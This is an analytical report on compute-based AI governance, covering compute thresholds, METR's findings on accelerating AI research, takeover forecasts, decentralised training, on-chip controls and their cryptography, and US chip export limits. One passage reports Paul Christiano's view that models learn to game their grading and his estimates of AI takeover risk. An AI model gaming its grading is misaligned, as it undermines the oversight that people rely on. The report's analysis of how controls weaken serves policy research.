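*cost per question = price per token × tokens per question*

The price of having a model do a task is the price per token times the number of tokens, and training compute isn't part of that calculation. The price per token depends on the size of the model, the cost of chips and electricity, how fully the company uses its chips and how much profit or loss it accepts. Roodman and Bye estimate that this price has fallen six times faster than the price of compute, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall. The number of tokens depends on how long the model reasons before it answers.

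Cheaper inference can even require more training. Suppose a developer halves the number of parameters and makes up for it by training on four times as much text:

*training before: 6 × N × D*

*training after: 6 × (N ÷ 2) × 4D = 12 × N × D*

The smaller model costs half as much to run but took twice as much compute to train. A company that expects millions of customers has good reason to train the smaller model. Its prices would fall, while its training run would move further above any legal threshold on training compute.

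Mixing up the two rates leads to large errors. A 13-fold annual fall would use up a tenfold safety margin in less than 11 months, while a threefold annual fall would take just over two years.

The price still matters for controls meant to limit how widely people can use an ability once a model exists. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. People who download such a model can run it without a data centre, though its developer may well have needed one to train it.

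### What happens to a fixed threshold

An ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.1 years if the requirement fell threefold a year, according to the formula for useful life. The table shows the same example at other rates, including both ends of Ho and colleagues' confidence interval.

| Time for the requirement to halve | Fall per year | Years to fall tenfold | FLOP needed after 3 years |
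|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 | 6.8 × 10²² |

The EU's AI Act places extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, on developers of models above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose some worrying ability required exactly that much compute when the Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months ago. If the requirement has fallen threefold a year, it would now be about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, with a range from 2.5 × 10²⁴ at the slow end of the interval to 2 × 10²³ at the fast end. In each case, a developer could now train a model with that ability and stay well below the threshold.

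DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with just under the threshold amount of compute. A developer who matched it a year later with methods three times as efficient would need only 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside estimates of training compute can also be off by a factor of three, which is as large as a year of progress at that rate.

Meanwhile, the largest developers are spending more on compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money also pays for inference and infrastructure, so it doesn't measure spending on training runs alone. But if training budgets grew fourfold a year, a developer would go from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP in 20 months.

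Whether the threshold is now too high or too low depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify only the few most advanced models, it becomes too low as budgets grow, because more ordinary commercial models exceed it. If it is meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, it becomes too high as efficiency improves. The Commission can amend the threshold, but no single number will serve both purposes for long.

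A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is still better at catching the first model with a new ability than at catching later ones, because the first will probably come from a company that can use far more compute than that. If the first model took 10²⁷ FLOP and the compute needed for the same ability kept falling threefold a year, it would reach the threshold in about 4.2 years. Regulators would have that long to learn what the ability can do before someone could train a model that has it without crossing the threshold.

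### Acceleration at the frontier

The rate may no longer be threefold. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees.

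METR's published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which summarises the assessment, reports a 1.9-fold increase in the pace of improvement, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

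When METR included models from other developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Which explanation is right affects whether the result applies to the whole industry.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that unreleased models make it hard to maintain that AI progress has been steady apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. He concedes that someone looking only at released models could see it that way. Readers can't check METR's full case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

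*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI doing part of the research, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Doubling the overall pace requires more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency, so on a logarithmic scale the two growth rates add. Call them *c* for compute and *a* for efficiency. If the total doubles while *c* stays the same, the new rate of efficiency growth has to be:

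*2 × (c + a) − c = c + 2a*

The new rate is 2.5 times the old one if compute used to contribute half as much growth as algorithmic efficiency did, and three times if they contributed equally. Cotra estimates 2.5 to three times. By the same formula, the multiple would be above three if compute contributed more, as Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023.

If the compute needed for a given ability starts out falling threefold a year, Cotra's multiples would raise that rate to 16- to 27-fold a year. A tenfold margin would then last eight to ten months, and the hundredfold margin between 10²⁷ and 10²⁵ FLOP would last about a year and a half instead of 4.2 years.

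These numbers are much less certain than the historical rate, because METR measured how fast scores rose, and nobody has published a measurement of how fast the compute needed for a fixed score is falling inside Anthropic. For now, only one company has these gains, and it keeps its methods secret. Other developers must discover or obtain those methods before a threshold erodes at that speed for everyone.

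It is also unclear how long the faster pace can last. Cotra notes that each new improvement takes more work to find than the one before. She estimates that researchers need to work about ten times faster, with AI's help, to keep overall progress at double its old rate. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If better algorithms need more compute to be useful, as in the extreme formula above, chips will eventually limit progress however good the automated researchers become. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

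Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the accelerated-progress threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

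### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts of AI progress range from next year to the middle of the century, in large part because forecasters are predicting different things.

The most alarming forecasts come from Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training models from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him describing a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as powerless to stop them as an individual would be against the US military. The reasoning behind the warning, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is that training rewards models for high scores, and they are learning to get those scores by gaming the grading instead of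 doing what people want.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives Christiano's one-year estimate, and *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives his three-year estimate. Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) includes a separate estimate of the chance that AI capable of overthrowing a government will exist. This is more likely than a takeover because an AI could have that power without using it.

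The later dates come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, gives the panel's dates for a very demanding milestone, an AI system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel gave much earlier dates for a narrower test, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours.

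| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | about 10% within a year | none stated |
| Christiano | AI takeover | near 50% within three years | AI companies take no proactive steps |
| Christiano | AI able to overthrow a government exists | 1 in 3 within a year | no slowdown |
| Panel's superforecasters | AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | median 2028 | none stated |
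| Panel's experts | the same | median 2030 | none stated |
| Panel's superforecasters | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2047 | it happens this century |
| Panel's experts | the same | median 2050 | it happens this century |

Someone could consistently accept the dates at both ends of the table, because AI might become dangerous through skill at hacking or weapons design long before it could outperform the best lawyers, teachers and managers. The panel's milestone is late almost by definition, since it covers every occupation and the slowest one sets the date. But there is also real disagreement. Many people who expect AI to need until 2047 for professional work would presumably reject a one-in-three chance that AI will be able to overthrow a government by next November.

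Recent forecasts of narrower progress have tended to be too slow. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, up from about five. Cotra (2026) acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already reached about 12 hours by early March. That measurement was very noisy, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Mowshowitz cites another low forecast, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, well below METR's central estimate.

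Both misses were on tasks with clear right answers, where METR also found the acceleration. They are a reason to doubt late dates for coding and AI research, but they are weaker evidence about the occupations that push the panel's medians towards 2050, because success in those is hard to define.

Whether hardware controls would arrive in time depends heavily on which forecast is used. Christiano's three years end in November 2029. Firmware licences could be in place by then if governments treated this as an emergency, but on Petrie and Aarne's estimates, guarantee hardware built into new chips would cover most of the stock in August 2030 at the earliest. The panel's dates for its broader milestone fall more than a decade after even the slowest timetable for controls ends, in late 2034. None of the forecasts specifies how much compute it would take to train the system it describes, so a control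 could be finished before any of these dates and still have its threshold set at the wrong level.

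## Which technical assumptions do the controls rest on, and which are weakening?

A control can arrive on time with a sensible threshold and still fail if its technical assumptions are wrong. Its designers make assumptions about where training happens and what it looks like from outside. They also rely on a few chip makers to install the control and on cryptography to protect it. Some controls depend on these assumptions much more than others.

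| Assumption | Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Export limits | Data centre verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training happens at one tightly connected site | Only for caps on the links between chips | Not needed | Needed if inspectors check sites separately |
| Training looks different from inference | Needed for limits on training | Not needed | Needed if the rules restrict only training |
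| Few firms make advanced chips | Needed | Needed | Makes it easier to find all the chips |
| The cryptography in the chip is sound | Needed | Not needed | Needed for signed measurements |

An export limit can still work even if companies completely change how they train models, but it stops being effective once the buyer can get similar chips domestically. An on-chip licence check depends on both the manufacturer and the mathematics behind it.

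### Training in one place

Developers have usually trained each leading model in one building because the chips have to exchange data constantly. In the standard method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different share of the text. Each group calculates an adjustment to the parameters, then the groups average their adjustments so that they all start the next step with the same updated model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says this cycle happens several times a second.

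Over a home internet connection, the method is hopeless. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the case of a model with 671 billion parameters and an upload speed of 60 million bits per second. Each update has to travel both ways, at 32 bits per parameter:

*2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days*

Training takes about 235,000 updates, so the run would last some 5,000 years.

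Low-communication training makes the exchanges rarer and smaller. The best-known method, DiLoCo, dates from 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, *H*, without contacting the others. It then reports how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange:

*average change = mean over all sites of (parameters at last exchange − parameters now)*

A second optimiser applies the average change to the shared model, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site continues training from the result. With *H* at 500, traffic falls 500-fold, and Epoch AI reports only a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight reduces quality about as much as losing a third of the compute. By extrapolation, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single site to produce an equally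 good model.

The exchanges themselves can also shrink. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they call the largest training run yet over the internet. Their software splits the changes into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest from each block. A value takes 2 bits, and its position in the block takes another 12:

*(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146-fold compression*

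The participants exchanged changes once every 30 steps, so the total saving was about 4,400-fold. Each computer keeps whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next round, so it eventually sends small changes that persist.

The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than LLaMA-2 on some other tests. LLaMA-2 is an old model, so the comparison shows that the method works at this size but gives little evidence about whether it can produce a competitive model today. Each participant had to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so this was not a network of home computers.

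Covenant-72B used about 5 percent of the EU's compute threshold. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind used a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, they would catch up around mid-2031.

Bandwidth probably won't prevent that, but a shortage of willing chip owners might. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, is the biggest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak, it could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI doesn't expect internet training to reach the frontier this decade, but 20-fold growth from Covenant-72B would take it past a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a year, in the spring of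 2027.

Large companies have their own reasons to spread training across several sites, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate development from community training over the internet. One reason is that few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity to a single site. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, quoted in *multicluster training*, calls training across data centres "inevitable" at the scale companies are reaching. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* from Epoch AI finds that a 10-gigawatt run could be split among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

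Another reason is that chips break down, and in conventional training one failure interrupts the whole cluster. The average time between failures in a cluster is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, divides the chips into independent "learners" that send their changes to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser waits for a minimum number of learners, then for a short grace period, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that breaks down misses some rounds and rejoins later. In simulations with 2.4 million chips, conventional training did useful work 40 percent of the time, even when it could shrink to continue without failed parts. With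 16 learners, the figure rose to 86 percent. At 150,000 chips, the gain was smaller, from 88 to 99 percent.

The real experiments used only about a thousand chips, so performance at millions of chips is a prediction. But Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Sending every parameter once over such a link, at 16 bits each, takes 38 to 96 seconds, far too slow for an exchange at every training step.

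Big companies are weakening the assumption that a frontier training run needs one building. The assumption that it needs one rich owner with very large buildings has held up much better. If a company trains across six sites, an inspector can still visit all six, and a meter in each chip works the same way wherever the chip is, as long as somebody adds up the readings.

Rules that treat each cluster separately have weakened more. Ansari notes that the American reporting order of 2023 defined a large cluster partly by internal networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, so it would have counted DeepMind's four regions as separate clusters. Caps on chip-to-chip links have weakened even more. One proposal would have limited each chip to 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group. That is 8 gigabits per second, more than the whole connection between two of DeepMind's regions.

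### Telling training from inference

Enforcing a limit on training requires a way to recognise training. This has been fairly easy in a cooperative data centre, because training uses a lot of power for weeks and sends many parameter updates over the network. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory use have identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs.

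Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder to draw. Here the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts automatically, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference. For a model with *N* active parameters, the operations per token are roughly:

*making the attempt: 2 × N*

*learning from it: 2 × N forward + 4 × N backward*

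By this count, ordinary inference is a quarter of the arithmetic, or a third if the model that made the attempt is exactly up to date, because the developer can then reuse the first forward pass. Inference takes a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic, because a model generates one token at a time and has to fetch its parameters from memory for each one, leaving the arithmetic circuits idle much of the time. Epoch AI says that making the attempts takes more chip-hours than the backward pass.

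In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run by the company Prime Intellect that drew on more than 800 computers, inference used four times as much compute as training. The developers deliberately shifted the balance toward inference. When all the attempts at a problem scored the same, the model could learn nothing from them, so the software discarded them before the backward pass. INTELLECT-2 was also a small project by the standards of leading companies, with a 32-billion-parameter model, so its four-to-one ratio may not apply to their runs.

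A chip generating attempts for reinforcement learning does the same work as a chip answering customers. An inspector who measures power and traffic at the chip can't tell the two uses apart, and has to find out whether the output went to a customer or into an update of the model. The main training run on text is still large and recognisable, so a rule aimed at that stage remains mostly effective.

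Heavy computation at run time is a different problem because it involves no training. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it answer a question 100 times and pick the best answer. The second method uses about 100 times as much compute as answering once. A meter that counts training operations would read zero, even if the extra computation took the model past some dangerous level of ability. Ansari finds almost no research on how hardware could govern run-time computation.

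Some designs, such as Petrie's security blocks, avoid having to distinguish training from serving customers by counting every operation against a chip's allowance. But answering millions of customers can take more compute than training the model did, so an allowance small enough to prevent a large training run would also shut down a popular service. A guarantee processor might do better by certifying that a chip has not performed certain operations. Ansari lists this among the abilities its designers describe, though the whole architecture is at an early stage.

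What counts as training has changed quickly. Epoch AI dates the rise of reinforcement learning for reasoning models to 2024. A major chip redesign takes three years, so engineers who settled on a definition of training in 2023 would have shipped chips this year with a definition that was already out of date.

### Who can make the chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms need a government that can order the manufacturer to build them in, and export limits need buyers who have no other supplier. Both conditions held easily in 2023. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could then make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or better, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were making the most advanced ones.

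Huawei is now the main challenger. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that it will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The training version will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), and Huawei now follows an annual cycle, as Nvidia does. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) says that Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best. Huawei partly compensates by using its own memory and linking many chips into large clusters. It is also exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

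Peddie also reports Huawei's admission that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. For a control on chips, the quantity produced matters more than the launch date. The shortage suggests that Chinese firms are catching up in design much faster than in manufacturing. That would explain why the experts Ansari cites seem to contradict each other. One puts Chinese chip making "generations behind" in areas such as extreme-ultraviolet lithography, while another sees Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs.

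Huawei's in-house memory at least partly removes one dependency on foreign suppliers. Lithography looks like the hardest dependency to remove, because Dutch export restrictions keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

Even a small share of chip production outside a control scheme would leave a lot of compute uncontrolled, as old chips do. If outside manufacturers had made 5 percent of today's 20.2 million leading chips, and each matched an H100, those million chips could do about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

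### Cryptography that no update can replace

On-chip licences are only as secure as the signatures on them. A signature is safe as long as nobody can work out the authority's private key from the public key in the chip, which would require solving a mathematical problem with no known fast solution. Petrie's off-switch uses ECDSA, a common signature method based on elliptic curves. Anyone who broke ECDSA could write licences that every chip using it would accept.

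When a signature method becomes unsafe, engineers can install a new one on a website. A chip is different because the check that decides whether to accept an update is part of the hardware. On the H100, Secure Boot relies on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. If an attacker can forge the manufacturer's signature, the attacker's firmware passes the same check as a genuine repair. Engineers make this check permanent because an attacker could rewrite any check that software can rewrite. As a result, the chip lacks crypto-agility, the ability to switch cryptographic methods. Ansari notes that when a method built into hardware becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the hardware.

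This problem used to look distant. The standard methods had survived decades of public attempts to break them, and cryptographers expected the main threat to come from quantum computers, probably with some warning. The US standards agency NIST has already issued post-quantum standards, based on different mathematics, to prepare for that threat.

AI has made the timing much less predictable. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that its researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most common cipher for encrypting data.

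*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says the HAWK attack is easy to confirm because anyone can run the code, which recovers keys from a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. The AES result takes more expert work to check. The HAWK attack is a warning to chip designers in particular that a scheme built for the post-quantum era can still turn out to be weak.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed,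 so any chip that uses an affected algorithm has had the weakness since it was made.

Nobody outside a small group knows whether ECDSA is affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent. Even so, the companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

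They can do that because most of their cryptography is in software. If a chip maker changed the signature method in a design today, the first chips would ship in about three years and would take roughly three more to displace the older ones. A post-quantum version of the signature-checking circuit may also need more than the 9,000 logic gates Petrie estimated, because signatures under NIST's main post-quantum standard are nearly 40 times as long as typical ECDSA signatures.

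### Twenty mechanisms at four levels of readiness

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, surveyed 20 proposed controls in April 2026 and rated how close each was to use. Seven monitor chip activity, six verify claims about that activity, and seven enforce rules. The ratings use an adapted version of the nine-point technology readiness scale, and some controls have two ratings because they have an easy version and a hard version.

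| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, off-switches, guarantee processors |
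| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Ansari asks which controls suit a national regulator, an agreement between two states, a treaty among many states or voluntary action by companies. A national regulator can do a lot with existing tools, because it can demand records from a cloud provider and punish false ones. Treaty members can't rely on each other's companies in this way, so they need evidence that doesn't depend on trust.

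Ansari puts six controls at the core of treaty verification: metering, proof of training (which lets an inspector replay parts of a run from saved records), guarantee processors, off-switches, physical inspection and controls on chip-making supplies. The first four still require research, which reflects the survey's central point that the controls treaties need most are the least ready.

The mismatch is real, but slightly less neat than the ratings suggest. Inspection and supply controls are usable now, and Ansari also rates chip registries and power monitoring highly for treaties. But physical inspection may be less ready than its top rating implies. According to a separate study Ansari cites, the most rigorous kind of audit, with short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips, is not yet feasible.

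A control's readiness also depends on whom it must resist. The H100 already has counters that record its operations and memory use, and a regulator could adapt them fairly cheaply for companies that cooperate. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an attacker, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. A government laboratory could alter individual chips under a microscope, though doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore thinks treaty hardware should aim to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, and worries more about a state planting a flaw during design or manufacturing, which would put it in every chip.

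The ratings are one person's reading of published work. When sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious figure. Secret projects may be further along than published ones.

### Is the window closing?

The survey's most distinctive argument is that controls must be ready before chip making spreads. Ansari suggests that governments' leverage over manufacturers could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or about 2036 on optimistic ones. The survey uses CNAS estimates that developing the most important controls and deploying them widely would take 5.5 to eight years. A programme that started this month would therefore finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. If governments lose their leverage in 2032, even the fastest programme would have no time to spare. If they keep it until 2036, the programme would finish one to four years before then.

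The arithmetic is fine, but the closing dates are weak. They describe two scenarios, and Ansari doesn't derive them from data on factories or chip output. They also combine causes that work differently. The spread of chip making reduces a government's leverage over manufacturers. Distributed training, which Ansari includes in the pessimistic case, weakens controls that depend on seeing a single large cluster, some of which don't need new chips. It doesn't reduce leverage over manufacturers, because TSMC can build a meter into a chip however many sites the buyer uses.

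The window will also probably close gradually. A chip built with a working control in 2031 will still have it in 2036, and new manufacturers would take market share slowly. If outsiders supplied a tenth of new computing power in 2032 and a fifth in 2034, coverage would get worse each year without collapsing. But for a control that has to reach almost every chip in the world, the window has already started to close, because Huawei is selling AI chips now and has no reason to follow American design rules.

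The argument is strongest for controls that the United States and its allies impose on everyone else, but Ansari applies it mainly to treaties, where it is weaker. Under a treaty that included China, Beijing could hold Huawei to the terms as Washington held Nvidia to them. Covering two concentrated industries would be harder than covering one, but it would still involve few firms. Chinese production could even make an agreement easier to accept, since Ansari expects states that import their chips to resist giving exporters a remote off-switch. The leverage would disappear if a dozen countries could make advanced chips, but nothing in Huawei's announcements suggests that will happen by 2032.

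Using the leverage may also shorten the time it lasts. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, which finds that very strict export controls can speed up chip development in the rival country. A buyer who expects the next generation of American chips to contain an off-switch has a similar reason to look for another supplier.

The case for starting research now holds whether the right year is 2032 or 2036, since either date leaves little time for delay. The drawback of starting now is that engineers who want chips in production by 2030 have to choose a signature method next year, while the list of broken methods is still secret.

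## How long do export limits tied to chip specifications stay accurate?

Engineers don't face that choice with an export limit, because nobody has to build anything into a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, can publish a number and begin enforcing it the same day. Because the lead time is so short, the limit's usefulness depends almost entirely on how long the number stays accurate.

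These limits have also had a short useful life so far. BIS has set detailed performance limits for AI chips twice, in October 2022 and October 2023, and both times reports of an Nvidia chip just under the limits emerged within about a month. BIS then took 12 months to respond the first time and 18 the second. In November 2026 it added a limit on the total compute a data centre can supply to Chinese customers. Redesigning a chip does much less to weaken this kind of limit, but better training methods gradually make it less effective.

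### How the rules score a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

*TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length*

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations. Chip makers usually count both in their advertised speeds, so those figures already include the doubling.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips half the numbers because they are zero. The rules use the speed for dense calculations, which is half as high:

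*(1,979 ÷ 2) × 16 ≈ 15,800*

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the score stays the same. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also comes to about 15,800 each.

The second measure is performance density:

*performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres*

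The H100's area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. This measure targets small, efficient chips that each score low but that a buyer could combine into something powerful.

Neither measure covers how fast a chip moves data. The speed of the links between chips matters when thousands of chips train one model, and memory speed matters when a model generates text. The table gives all three figures for the chips in this history, from Nvidia's published specifications.

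| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

### The A800 and slower links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first limits on October 7, 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says the limits were meant to restrict China's access to advanced computing for weapons design, intelligence and surveillance. A chip needed a licence for China if its speed multiplied by its bit length reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 narrowly met both thresholds. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists the 600-gigabyte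 threshold with an effective date of October 21. BIS would presume against granting most licences.

Nvidia had some warning of the controls. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) notes that Nvidia and AMD had received notices in late August limiting their exports. By early November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second but its arithmetic speed unchanged. The H800, a similarly modified H100, followed in March 2023.

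Adding a new feature to a leading chip takes about three years, yet Nvidia's A800 appeared about ten weeks after the August notices. Nvidia didn't have to design a new chip, because slowing down or switching off part of a finished design is far easier than adding something to it. A manufacturer can therefore quickly get around a limit that depends on one specification, provided that customers will accept a chip that is weaker on that specification.

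The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap on October 17, 2023, more than 11 months after the A800 appeared. During that time, it reviewed 43 public comments on 78 topics and consulted its technical advisory committees, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Some companies had asked for more time before new rules take effect. BIS gave them 30 days and said that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire chip-making equipment and stockpile components.

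### The H20 and faster memory

The 2023 rule dropped the test of link speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS's reason, which was that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". For data-centre chips, the new thresholds were:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence required |
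| 1,600 to 4,799 | 5.92 or more | licence required |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | licence required, unless the exporter notifies BIS and qualifies for an exception |
| 1,600 to 4,799 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | the same |

Reports of the H20 appeared in November 2023, within weeks of the rule, and Nvidia began selling it in 2024. Its TPP is 2,368, just 32 points below the threshold of 2,400. Only the last two density tests still applied, and the chip avoided those too because its density was 2.9, below 3.2. Nvidia had used a chip as large as the H100 and switched off most of its arithmetic capacity. Dividing the low TPP by the large area gave a low density, so a test meant for small, efficient chips didn't cover a large, deliberately inefficient one.

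The 2023 export limit went out of date in two ways. First, Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within it. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), which is a serious handicap for the main training run on text. But its memory is faster, and *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that it is about 20 percent ahead of the H100 at inference. That looked like a modest concession in 2023. Then reinforcement learning made inference a large part of training, so the H20 became more useful than the people who set the limit had reason to expect.

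### Washington changes its mind

In April 2025, nearly 18 months after the second set of limits, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. The government had started to regulate the feature that made the H20 valuable, but it did not change the published thresholds.

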